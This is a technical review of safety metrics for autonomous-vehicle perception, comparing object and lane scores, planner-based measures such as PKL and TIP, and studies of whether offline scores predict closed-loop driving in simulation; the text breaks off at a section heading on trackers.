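A score that includes speed needs a model of how the car and the objects around it will move. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) takes its model partly from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical model of careful driving from 2017 that defines minimum safe distances ahead and to the side.

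For each frame, the tester predicts where the car and all labelled objects will be over the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. An object is safety-critical if the detector missed it and it would come closer than the RSS distance. The tester then estimates the impact speed of a collision with it and assigns a factor:

| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 0.9 |
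| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death likely | 0 |

The metric multiplies a conventional accuracy score by the lowest factor in the frame. Late detections lower the result further, and the metric requires tighter boxes around nearby objects than around distant ones.

In one KITTI scene, the detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, which made the safety score 0. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the recording to create the collision, so the scene illustrates the score but is not evidence of how often such misses happen.

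They also scored three image-based detectors on KITTI and on simulated roads:

| | YOLOv3 | Faster-RCNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI: mAP | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| KITTI: safety score | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Motorway: recall | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Motorway: safety score | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Country road: recall | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Country road: safety score | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

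On KITTI, Faster-RCNN is well ahead of YOLOv3 in mAP but marginally behind it in safety. On the motorway, RRC found the fewest objects but got the best safety score, because it found more of the ones that mattered. Its score of 0.79 on the country road is harder to interpret. RRC found only 14% of the labelled objects there but still scored close to the top band, largely because the scene contained only two objects, one of them too far away to be relevant.

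Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, avoid fixed injury classes and give every object a criticality between 0 and 1. They assume that the car and the object both keep their current velocity. From this they calculate how close the two will come and when, and combine three values:

κ_d = max(0, 1 − (current distance / D)²)

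κ_r = max(0, 1 − (closest distance / R)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (time until closest / T)²)

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

The tester chooses the limits D, R and T. If D is 30 metres, R is 20 metres and T is 8 seconds, a car 15 metres away that will pass within 4 metres in 2 seconds has a criticality of 0.999. A car 27 metres away and driving away has a criticality of 0.19, so missing it counts about a fifth as much.

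The constant-velocity assumption can hide a danger. If D is 20 metres, a car 25 metres ahead travelling at the same speed has a criticality of zero, although its driver might brake at any moment.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use these values to weight recall and precision, so that each missed object lowers recall, and each false alarm lowers precision, according to its criticality. They treat precision as a measure of reliability because a false object in the car's path can force an unnecessary stop. A third score, critical average precision, combines the two in the same way as ordinary average precision.

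The weighted recall adds up the criticalities of the detected objects, as implied by the detector's output, and divides the sum by the total true criticality of all objects. Overestimating the criticality of one object can therefore offset missing another. If the detector finds a car with a criticality of 0.5 but its output implies 0.9, and it misses another car with a criticality of 0.4, the weighted recall is 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 1.

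The ranking of detectors also depends on the chosen limits. Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on nuScenes cars under 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. The ranking differed from that by average precision in 567 combinations when a match required a centre distance below 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 when it required one below 4 metres. But the differences between the leading detectors were small. In one combination, chosen because it changed the ranking most, the detector with the best average precision (0.874 against 0.872) scored lower than its closest rival on the critical version (0.884 against 0.891). A developer could use such a result to choose between two similar detectors, but only after justifying the limits for the intended roads.

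### Lane detection and joint scores

A car can also crash because it misjudges its lane. *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lane safety metric that checks whether the detected lane reaches far enough ahead for the car to stop, and whether following its centre line would keep the car in the true lane. If the car would leave its lane, the score depends on what is beside the lane, such as a pavement or oncoming traffic, and on the likely impact speed.

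In one constructed case, a car travels at 100 km/h and the system detects the right-hand lane marking for 60 metres but the left-hand one for only 30. All the detected points are correct, so precision is about 100%, and recall is about 75%, which gives an F1 score of about 0.86. If the lane ended where the left-hand detection does, the car, braking at 7.5 m/s², would still be travelling at about 65 km/h when it got there. Under the metric, a collision at that speed counts as probably fatal and the score is 0.

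In another case, both markings are displaced symmetrically by more than 10 cm, the limit for a match. Precision and recall are close to zero, but the centre line is nearly right and the safety score is 0.95.

Tests of two trained lane detectors in a driving simulator produced similar disagreements between F1 and safety scores. LaneATT had almost the same F1 score on two country roads (0.57 and 0.56), but its safety scores were 0.62 and 0.13. However, the zero in the constructed case is a worst-case judgement, based on the assumption that the lane ends just beyond the detected marking, which is not true of most roads.

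Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine lane and object detection in one score. For vehicles, the criticality of a missed object depends mainly on the time to collision, the time until the two would collide on their present courses:

criticality = 1 / (1 + exp(3 × (time to collision − 2.5 s)))

This gives a criticality of 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Separate terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian counts as fully critical within the distance they could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres. Statistical models fitted to real accidents estimate how severe a collision would be. The weight of a miss is its criticality multiplied by this severity. The metric is designed to give the worst object 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the second worst four times, so that many harmless successes cannot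 hide one dangerous failure.

The object score S_obj and the lane score S_lane then form a joint score:

S = 1 − [((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

If the lane score is perfect and the object score is zero, this formula gives 0.13, while a plain average would give 0.5. A last step lowers the score if the missed object is inside the car's estimated lane, and raises it slightly if a correctly detected lane keeps the car away from the object.

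Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this on 159 accident scenarios from DeepAccident, a simulated data set. In one, the perception system misses a car approaching a junction from the left. As the car comes closer, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenarios, the mean F1 for objects was 0.97 and the mean joint score was 0.55. The detections came from a statistical model of a lidar, and every scenario ended in a collision. The results therefore show how the two scores respond to dangerous misses, but not how often a real detector makes them.

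Other researchers could have chosen different values for most of the numbers in these scores. Volk and colleagues set the factors of 0.5 and 0.75 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, not by using injury rates. They labelled a total between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" and described it as carrying a low probability of minor injuries. In LSM and EPSM, the same band has the same risk description but is labelled "bad".

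The researchers limit what they claim a high score means. Volk and colleagues write that their score does not guarantee safety, because it covers only object perception, and prediction and planning matter equally. The papers on LSM and EPSM contain similar statements. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that they did not aim to show that any of their nine detectors is safe or reliable. In 2022, Liao and colleagues went somewhat further, writing that a full score guarantees that a detector performed safely, but only according to their own requirement.

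### Measuring the change in the plan

Planner-based scores replace such hand-chosen weights with a planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures the difference between the two plans. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

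D_KL(p ‖ q) = sum over positions of p × log(p / q)

PKL = sum over future times of D_KL(plan from true objects ‖ plan from detected objects)

A perfect detector has a PKL of zero. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A false pedestrian far from the road leaves these probabilities unchanged and adds nothing to the PKL. A false car directly ahead might reverse them, for a PKL of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76.

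The planner is a neural network that Philion and colleagues trained on about 1.2 million car trajectories from nuScenes. Its input is a map and the bounding boxes from the past two seconds, drawn on a top view of 77 by 77 metres. For each quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30 cm square. It predicts where human drivers go and does not control a vehicle. In tests with the true boxes, the position it gave the highest probability was off by 1.27 metres on average.

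Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from nuScenes scenes. PKL rose more when those vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. They then applied PKL to MEGVII, a leading lidar detector at the time. In MEGVII's worst scene, it reported a false object directly in front of the car, which made a truck ahead appear to move backwards. In its best scene, it reported several pedestrians who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and the plan stayed the same.

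Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in a scene was more dangerous. In 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed, workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. This is a fair sign that PKL matches common sense better than NDS does, but it is weaker evidence about danger because the comments suggested that some workers had misunderstood the task. The researchers do not recommend using PKL alone, and note that a robotaxi also needs to detect people on the pavement who do not affect its current path.

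PKL assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the few seconds of the plan. It also scores a change of plan the same in either direction, so an unnecessary stop can get the same score as driving into an obstacle. In the example above, the falsely detected car turned a plan to drive on into a plan to stop. If the car ahead were real and the detector missed it, the probabilities would be swapped and the PKL would again be 1.76.

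In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) object that PKL depends on one particular neural planner. A poor result could come from the detector or the planner, and most real vehicles use other kinds of planner. They instead propose a cost function that adds up penalties for actions such as leaving the lane centre, steering or braking sharply, and coming close to others. They learn the weight of each penalty from recorded human driving. A road user's importance is how steeply the cost changes when its reported position shifts slightly.

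Ivanovic and Pavone built this sensitivity into average precision by tightening the matching distance for important road users. If the sensitivity is 1, a 2-metre limit becomes 1 metre. MEGVII's average precision for cars fell, so some of its position errors involved cars that were important for planning. Ivanovic and Pavone also observed that the people nearest the car are often on the pavement and barely affect its plan, which is an argument against weighting errors by distance alone.

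### When the path stays the same

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that how much an error changes a car's path is a poor guide to the harm it causes. A wide detour around a nonexistent traffic cone changes the path much more than a slight swerve into a real cone, but the detour only loses time. In another example, a detector falsely reports a cone on each side of the lane. The car drives between them as it would on an empty road, but the planner rates that path as much riskier. Comparing the chosen paths would not reveal this error. PKL might register part of it, because it compares probabilities and not just the most likely path.

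The method, called TIP after the paper's title, therefore examines how the planner compares actions. It assumes that the planner gives each possible action a utility, a number for how good its result would be, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. TIP measures an error by how much it changes the difference in expected utility between the best action and the alternatives.

Li and Yang illustrate this with a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide. A cone is between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, but the perception system places it between 0 and 1 metre to the left. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise, while braking hard has a utility of −5. With the true position, driving on is better by 5 points. With the perceived position, a collision would be certain if the car drove on, so braking appears better by 5 points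 and the car stops.

A smaller error can cause a problem without changing the car's path. Suppose the system places the cone between 0.6 and 1.6 metres to the left, with every position equally likely. The planner then calculates a 40% chance of a collision and an expected utility of −4 for driving on. This is still better than the −5 for braking, so the car drives on as before, but the margin has shrunk from 5 points to 1. Moving the perceived cone another 15 cm towards the car's path would make the car brake.

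Li and Yang split each error into a planning-critical part, which changes the comparison between two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which does not. In their cone example, a third of the error, measured by squared magnitude, is planning-critical. Testers can then compare different kinds of error, such as a wrong speed and a wrong size, by their effect on the same decision.

TIP needs a planner with an explicit utility function, which a network that turns sensor data directly into a path may not have. Somebody also has to choose the utilities, although Li and Yang describe their approach as unbiased because it draws the consequences of an error from the planning process alone. If hard braking had a utility of −12 in their example, the car would drive on even if its planner calculated a 100% chance of hitting the cone, so the original perception error would no longer change its path.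 A team that scores perception with its own planner also has to recompute the scores whenever it changes the planner, which Hoss and colleagues considered impractical.

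## Whether offline scores predict driving in simulation

Scores that weight errors by their consequences are based on arguments about which errors are likely to cause harm. Researchers can test these arguments in a driving simulator. They run the same simulated car with each of several detectors and check whether detectors with better offline scores (scores computed from recorded data) also lead to fewer collisions. They usually summarise the result with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 or −1 if a plot of collisions against scores puts all the detectors on a sloping straight line, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. r should be negative, because better detectors should lead to fewer collisions, but the two main studies of object detectors report it without the minus sign.

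### Sixteen lidar detectors in one car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight lidar detector designs and saved a copy of each after 36 and 72 hours of training, which helped ensure that the 16 models varied in quality. Each model then drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source city traffic simulator. All of them used the same tracker and the same planner, a neural network called PlanT. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the driving differed only because of how the models detected other road users.

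Schreier and colleagues recorded the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The last column of the table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from r and the number of models.

| Offline measure | r with driving score | r with collisions | 95% interval for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
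| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | below 0.805 | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Average precision, weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Average shift of the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| Shift of the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.23 to 0.87 |

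The calculation uses Fisher's transformation, where n is the number of models:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For average precision, z is 1.488 with a margin of 0.544, so the interval for z runs from 0.945 to 2.032, which corresponds to correlations from 0.74 to 0.97. The interval for NDS is nearly the same, so the study gives no reason to prefer either score for predicting collisions. Even the interval for the planner-based measure in the fifth row, which has an r of 0.770, overlaps the NDS interval between 0.75 and 0.92.

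Overlapping intervals do not prove that two scores predict equally well, because both are compared with the same collisions from the same 16 models. Under Williams's test, which accounts for the shared data, the gap between 0.955 and 0.903 would be statistically significant only if the two versions of average precision correlated with each other at about 0.96 or more. That is quite possible, but the paper does not report the correlation. However, two copies of one design are not independent models, so the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

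Schreier and colleagues suggest that many collisions happen when the system misses a road user directly in front of the car, which may explain the advantage of distance weighting. But the same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score, because it favours defensive cars that complete less of their route.

The weak result for the planner-based measures was less expected. Schreier and colleagues ran the planner on the true objects and on the detected ones, and measured how far apart the two paths were. That distance is a poor guide to harm, as Li and Yang argued. The measure also averages over all frames of a route, so the few seconds before a crash hardly affect it. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or Li and Yang's TIP, and they warn only against using planner-based measures on their own.

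These correlations probably overstate how well each offline score predicts collisions. Schreier and colleagues computed each detector's scores from the log of its own drive, so the scores cover the same encounters in which the collisions happened. Scores from a benchmark that another car recorded in another city would probably predict the collisions less well. But computing the scores took only about four minutes, while driving the routes with one detector took three days.

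### Twelve camera models and one pedestrian

In *USC*, a revised version of their paper on safe box placement, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested their own score in a much simpler setting. A pedestrian crosses the path of a self-parking car in the Prescan simulator, and the car brakes fully whenever it detects an object within its braking range. They varied the pedestrian's type, speed and timing as well as the lighting, and ran 100 simulations for each of 12 camera-based models.

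| Offline score | r with collision rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| mAUSC (how well boxes cover the near side of objects) | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| NDS-USC (average of NDS and mAUSC) | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

Average precision predicted driving much less well here than in CARLA, although the intervals for 0.699 and 0.903 overlap and chance may explain part of the gap. The two study designs also favour different scores. Schreier and colleagues used KITTI's strict overlap rule, so their average precision already measured accurate placement. Liao and colleagues based their mAP on the looser nuScenes distance rule, under which a pedestrian reported somewhat too far away still counts as found.

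That error mattered a great deal in the parking test, because at 3 m/s a box placed 1 metre too far away delays braking by a third of a second. The models detected the pedestrian in most of the simulations, so collisions depended largely on where they placed the box, which mAUSC measures. In some runs, though, a model never detected the pedestrian. Unlike mAUSC, NDS accounts for these misses, which may be why the average of the two scores predicted the results best. Detecting the right objects probably matters more in city traffic, which involves many more kinds of encounter.

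The choice of models also differed. Ten of the 12 models in the parking test were versions of a single detector, PGD. Liao and colleagues retrained five with an ordinary objective and five with one that also rewards covering the true box. The two groups had almost the same average NDS (50.7% and 50.9%), but their mAUSC differed more (75.7% and 78.5%). A high correlation could therefore arise mainly because one group crashed less than the other. That would be good evidence for the new training objective, but weaker evidence that NDS-USC can rank unrelated detectors.

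Neither study tested the other's best score. The values of 0.955 for distance-weighted precision and 0.925 for NDS-USC come from different cars, detectors and traffic, so they cannot show which score is better.

### Why a ranking is not a collision rate

A correlation coefficient has no units, so it does not show how high the collision rate is. Suppose three detectors have an average precision of 60%, 70% and 80%, and cause 30, 20 and 10 collisions per 1,000 km. The correlation between average precision and collision rate is −1. It would still be −1 if they caused 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 collisions per 1,000 km, although the risk would be a thousand times lower. In either case, a developer could pick the best detector but could not tell from the correlation whether it is safe enough to use.

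Simulations of this size also measure failures that would be far too frequent for a car on the road. The 36 CARLA routes total 54 km. According to Bloomfield and colleagues' figures, human drivers in the United States crash about once every 340,000 to 800,000 km. A detector that caused one collision per run of all the routes would have more than 6,000 times that crash rate, though the dense simulated traffic may account for some of the difference. The errors that cause such frequent collisions may not be the ones that remain once a detector is good enough to deploy.

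Liao and colleagues tried in 2026 to turn a correlation into a number of collisions. They wanted to estimate how much roadside sensors would help automated cars at an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year. They used a linear formula:

fewer collisions = r × (spread of collisions / spread of detection scores) × gain in detection score

They set r to 0.8, guided by the parking test, and assumed a spread of 5 percentage points for the detection scores. For collisions, they used a spread of 2.34, the square root of the yearly average of 5.48, because that is how much a yearly count varies by chance. The sensors raised the detection score by 7.5 points, so the formula predicts 0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.81 fewer collisions a year.

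The slope of the line should reflect how collisions vary between better and worse detectors, but chance variation from year to year is unrelated to that. With these inputs, the formula always subtracts 1.2 times the square root of the original number of collisions, so an intersection with one collision a year would end up with minus 0.2. Liao and colleagues say that the estimate relies on strong assumptions, including the linear relation, and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies.

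A ranking may also not hold for another planner. Schreier and colleagues call their use of a single planner an important limitation, since other planners may rely on other properties of the detected objects. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared two planners in a closed-loop test. Both received the same objects and drove for 16 seconds at a time among road users who followed recorded paths. With perfect object data, PDM-Closed completed 89.7% of the drives without an at-fault collision, another violation or a stall. Diffusion Planner completed only 56.8%, so more than 40% of its drives failed for reasons that a better detector could not have fixed. When the researchers improved three detectors, PDM-Closed's success rate rose with all three, but Diffusion Planner's rose with only two.

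Correlations also shrink when all the models are good. If scores and collisions follow a straight line with constant scatter around it, and a developer keeps only models whose scores have a fraction u of the original spread, the new correlation is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Schreier and colleagues included half-trained detectors, which a developer choosing between finished products would never consider. If the detectors' scores had a quarter of the spread, their correlation with collisions would fall from 0.903 to 0.47. The underlying relationship between score and collisions would be the same, but the differences between models would be small compared with the scatter.

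Among good models, collisions are too rare to compare reliably. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several ways of choosing where in the camera image to run a detector, with 465 simulated drives for each. It counted a collision as preventable only if braking could have avoided it. The best method had two preventable collisions and the worst had eight. If the two were equally safe and the drives independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. The methods differed more clearly in how often the car braked hard unnecessarily or failed to brake when it should have. The paper therefore says that its experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety".

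### Models without a separate perception module

All these comparisons depend on the object list that the detector passes to the planner. End-to-end models, which go straight from sensor data to a path or steering commands, need no such list. Many still output boxes around objects, because training on this extra task helps the network learn useful internal features and makes the network easier to inspect. But the planning part typically works from the internal features rather than the finished boxes, so the model could draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through the pedestrian, or stop for a pedestrian without drawing a box.

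Some models are no longer designed to detect every object. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that generates 64 candidate paths and refines them step by step. During training, it learns to predict whether each path stays on the road and where the first road user the car would hit on that path will be. A tester cannot calculate this model's recall for pedestrians, because it is not meant to report them all. When Guo and colleagues replaced conventional mapping and prediction tasks with these narrower ones, the planning score on recorded data rose from 89.8 to 91.7 out of 100, although the model described less of the scene.

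Testers can compare a driving model's output with what a human or an expert program did in the same situation. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) examined how well this comparison predicts driving in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images and kept the half with the lowest offline error. The average squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed. Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The crashing network had made a brief, large mistake in a turn, which had little effect on its average error over the whole recording.

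The recordings also showed the road only from the expert's position. If a car drifts towards the kerb, its next steering command depends on a view the expert never had. Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras that pointed to the sides, which partly imitate the view from a car that has gone off course, and the correlation rose to 0.77.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this mismatch as one reason open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Another is that open-loop scores often penalise a plan that differs from the expert's but is equally good, such as overtaking a parked van slightly earlier. Recorded road users also do not react to the car. Closed-loop results are affected by the simulator's physics and by the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

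### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Newer open-loop tests score a plan by its likely consequences. NAVSIM takes real recordings, simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds, and lets everyone else move as they did in the recording. Its main score is

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × comfort + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures how well the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures how well it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a large enough time margin before a possible collision, and EP (ego progress) measures how far it gets along its route.

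Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM results with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a dangerous situation. The researchers found eight driving models with complete published results for both tests.

| Model | NAVSIM PDM score | NC (no collision) | EP (progress) | Bench2Drive driving score |
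|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is 0.90 between the PDM score and the driving score. With eight models, an approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The older measure, the average distance between the planned path and the expert's path, predicted the driving score much less well. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven models, while the values in their table give about −0.14. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

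Among the parts of the PDM score, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and the collision score only 0.45. The collision scores differ little, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5. Wang and colleagues also found that the product of DAC and progress, with no collision term, ranks the eight models exactly as well as the full PDM score. A score can therefore predict this closed-loop result well without directly measuring collisions.

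Bench2Drive's driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations, so it is not a collision rate. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score for a route by 0.6, so a car that hits one vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60, while a car that stops safely halfway scores 50. The best model in the table completed only 70% of the short routes without a violation.

SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight models but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say leads to penalties for driving slowly. This explanation fits the data poorly, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used here reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Caution could still have left the car stuck in traffic. Chance may also play a part, because a model's driving score varies by about 5 points from run to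 run and most published values come from one run. The eight models also differ in their sensors and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one part of the score.

### Comparing versions of one model

Developers more often choose between versions of their own model than between models from different laboratories. Guo and colleagues tested 20 versions of the driving model iPad, saved at random points after training stabilised, on recorded CARLA drives and on Bench2Drive. The overall open-loop score and the progress score correlated positively with closed-loop driving. The scores for collision avoidance and time to collision correlated negatively, so versions that collided less in the recordings tended to drive worse in closed loop.

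Guo and colleagues suggest that the negative correlation arises because the recorded road users do not react to the car. If the car merges in front of another vehicle, a recorded vehicle drives on and hits it, whereas one in a reactive simulation may brake. An open-loop collision score would then favour versions that never merge. This explanation is plausible but untested. Chance could also easily have produced the negative correlation, because all 20 versions came from late in training and probably differed little. Either way, a developer who chose the version with the best open-loop collision score would probably have missed the one that drove best.

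In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) looked for a better offline measure using 82 versions of TransFuser, a network that combines camera and lidar data. The versions differed in their sensors, internal networks and training time. The researchers also impaired some by randomly switching off 10% to 30% of the network during the test. All the versions drove the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used.

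Their measure, uncertainty-weighted error (UWE), gives more weight to situations in which the model is unsure. To find these, Aich and colleagues run the model several times on the same input, each time with different random parts switched off, and calculate the variance u of its outputs:

UWE = sum over error types of β × average of (u^γ × error)

UWE had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best conventional measure. A linear fit with a correlation of 0.69 explains just under half of the variation in driving scores. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained models raised UWE's correlation to 0.80. Part of UWE's gain over the conventional measure may come from fitting, because Aich and colleagues optimised the weights β and do not mention using a separate set of models to do so.

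Such correlations carry over poorly from one test to another. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues recommended a measure that only checks whether the model steers left, right or straight on when it should. This measure had a correlation of 0.65 with completed trips in a simple simulated town, but 0.22 with the driving score in the harder test of Aich and colleagues. The PDM score also did worse than UWE in the harder test, although it had ranked the eight models from different laboratories well.

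Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with small robot vehicles. Indoors, among toy obstacles and a traffic light, the uncertainty-weighted measure had the highest correlation with every outcome. On a pedestrian plaza, the plain average error predicted the driving score better. The comparison has not been made with full-size cars in traffic.

### The SparseDrive experiment

Liao and colleagues used SparseDrive to test whether safer box placement leads to safer plans. SparseDrive learns detection and planning together, so a change in the detection objective can affect the planned path. They changed only the detection objective, adding EC-IoU, which rewards boxes that cover the near side of an object. They averaged the results over ten training runs.

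| | Ordinary training | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 52.43% | 51.68% | 51.46% |
| EC-IoU of matched boxes | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |
| Collision rate of plans | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| Average distance from the human path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 29.7% with the stronger weighting. NDS fell too, so a developer who chose by NDS would have kept the version with the most collisions. The result supports the idea that the kind of detection error matters as well as the number of errors.

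Liao and colleagues describe this as a direct improvement in system-level safety, but the test was open-loop. They evaluated the plans on nuScenes recordings of human driving and counted a "collision" when the planned path overlapped a recorded road user. The car never carried out the plans, so other road users could not react to them. In the iPad experiment, this type of collision score correlated negatively with closed-loop driving, though on different data and with a different model.

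Recordings from nuScenes are also a weak test of planning. Guo and colleagues note that about 75% of its situations involve simple straight driving, and that AD-MLP, a model that uses no perception, does extremely well on it. The same model completed none of the Bench2Drive routes successfully.

The absolute difference is also small. Out of 10,000 plans, about 11 would collide after ordinary training and about 8 after training with EC-IoU. Liao and colleagues do not report how much the rate varied between the ten training runs. Rates this low are also sensitive to how collisions are calculated. *DriveMamba* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations placed obstacles on a grid of 50 cm squares, which made some plans appear to collide when they did not. A closed-loop test of the same models would show whether the improvement holds when the car follows its own plans.

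### What component metrics can still do for end-to-end models

A detection score can still help developers find faults in an end-to-end model that outputs boxes. If the car hits a cyclist in a simulation and the model drew no box around the cyclist, developers have reason to look for more training images of cyclists. If the box was correct, they can start with the planning part. The boxes are only a clue in both cases, because the planned path does not depend on them directly.

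Component metrics can also guide training, as EC-IoU did in SparseDrive, and catch regressions. But developers lose the contract between modules that Hoss and colleagues described. Limiting the errors in the boxes does not limit the errors in the path, because the planning part may use information the boxes leave out or ignore information they contain. The evidence for safe driving then has to come from tests of the complete model. The 2026 survey recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

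Developers can restore an interface by adding a separate emergency brake that responds to the detected boxes, like the one in the parking simulation. They could then set limits on missed and misplaced objects for the brake. These limits would cover only collisions that braking can prevent, which excludes most of the collisions on the simulated routes in *Check Your Blind Spots*.

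## How perception errors play out over time

Emergency brakes and planners both act on sequences of detections. Two detectors with the same recall can produce very different sequences, so limiting the share of missed objects does little to determine how the car behaves.

### Two detectors with 90% recall

Suppose two detectors each process ten frames a second and find 90% of pedestrians, counted frame by frame. The flickering detector misses each pedestrian in a random 10% of frames, regardless of what it reported in the previous frame. The selective detector always finds nine out of ten pedestrians and never finds the tenth, perhaps because of unusual clothing. The table compares the two as a car approaches one pedestrian for two seconds, or 20 frames.

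| | Flickering detector | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| At least one missed frame | 88% of approaches | 10% of approaches |
| At least five misses in a row | 1 approach in 7,000 | 1 approach in 10 |
| Pedestrian missed throughout | 1 approach in 10²⁰ | 1 approach in 10 |

The flickering detector would be more dangerous than the selective one if a single missed frame could cause a crash, but the selective detector is hundreds of times worse if only gaps of half a second or more matter.

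Real detectors fall between these extremes. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that misses in successive frames are correlated because hidden features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. In an example from KITTI, a detector steadily finds a car, misses it for three time steps, and then finds it again. The paper proposes giving each object a hidden state, either detectable or undetectable, that tends to persist from one frame to the next.

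A simple version is a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let a be the probability that a detected object is missed in the next frame, and b the probability that a missed object is found again in the next frame. Then

recall = b / (a + b)

average length of a gap = 1 / b frames

The flickering detector has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so its gaps last 1.1 frames on average. A detector with a = 1/90 and b = 0.1 also has a recall of 90%, but its gaps last ten frames, or one second, on average. While this second detector follows a single object, a gap of at least one second begins about every 26 seconds. With the flickering detector, a gap that long would begin about once every 35 years.

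Testers can estimate a and b only from labelled sequences in which they can follow each object from frame to frame and the labels are close together in time. nuScenes has labels for two frames a second, so a gap shorter than half a second can fall between labelled frames.

### What a tracker repairs and what it prolongs

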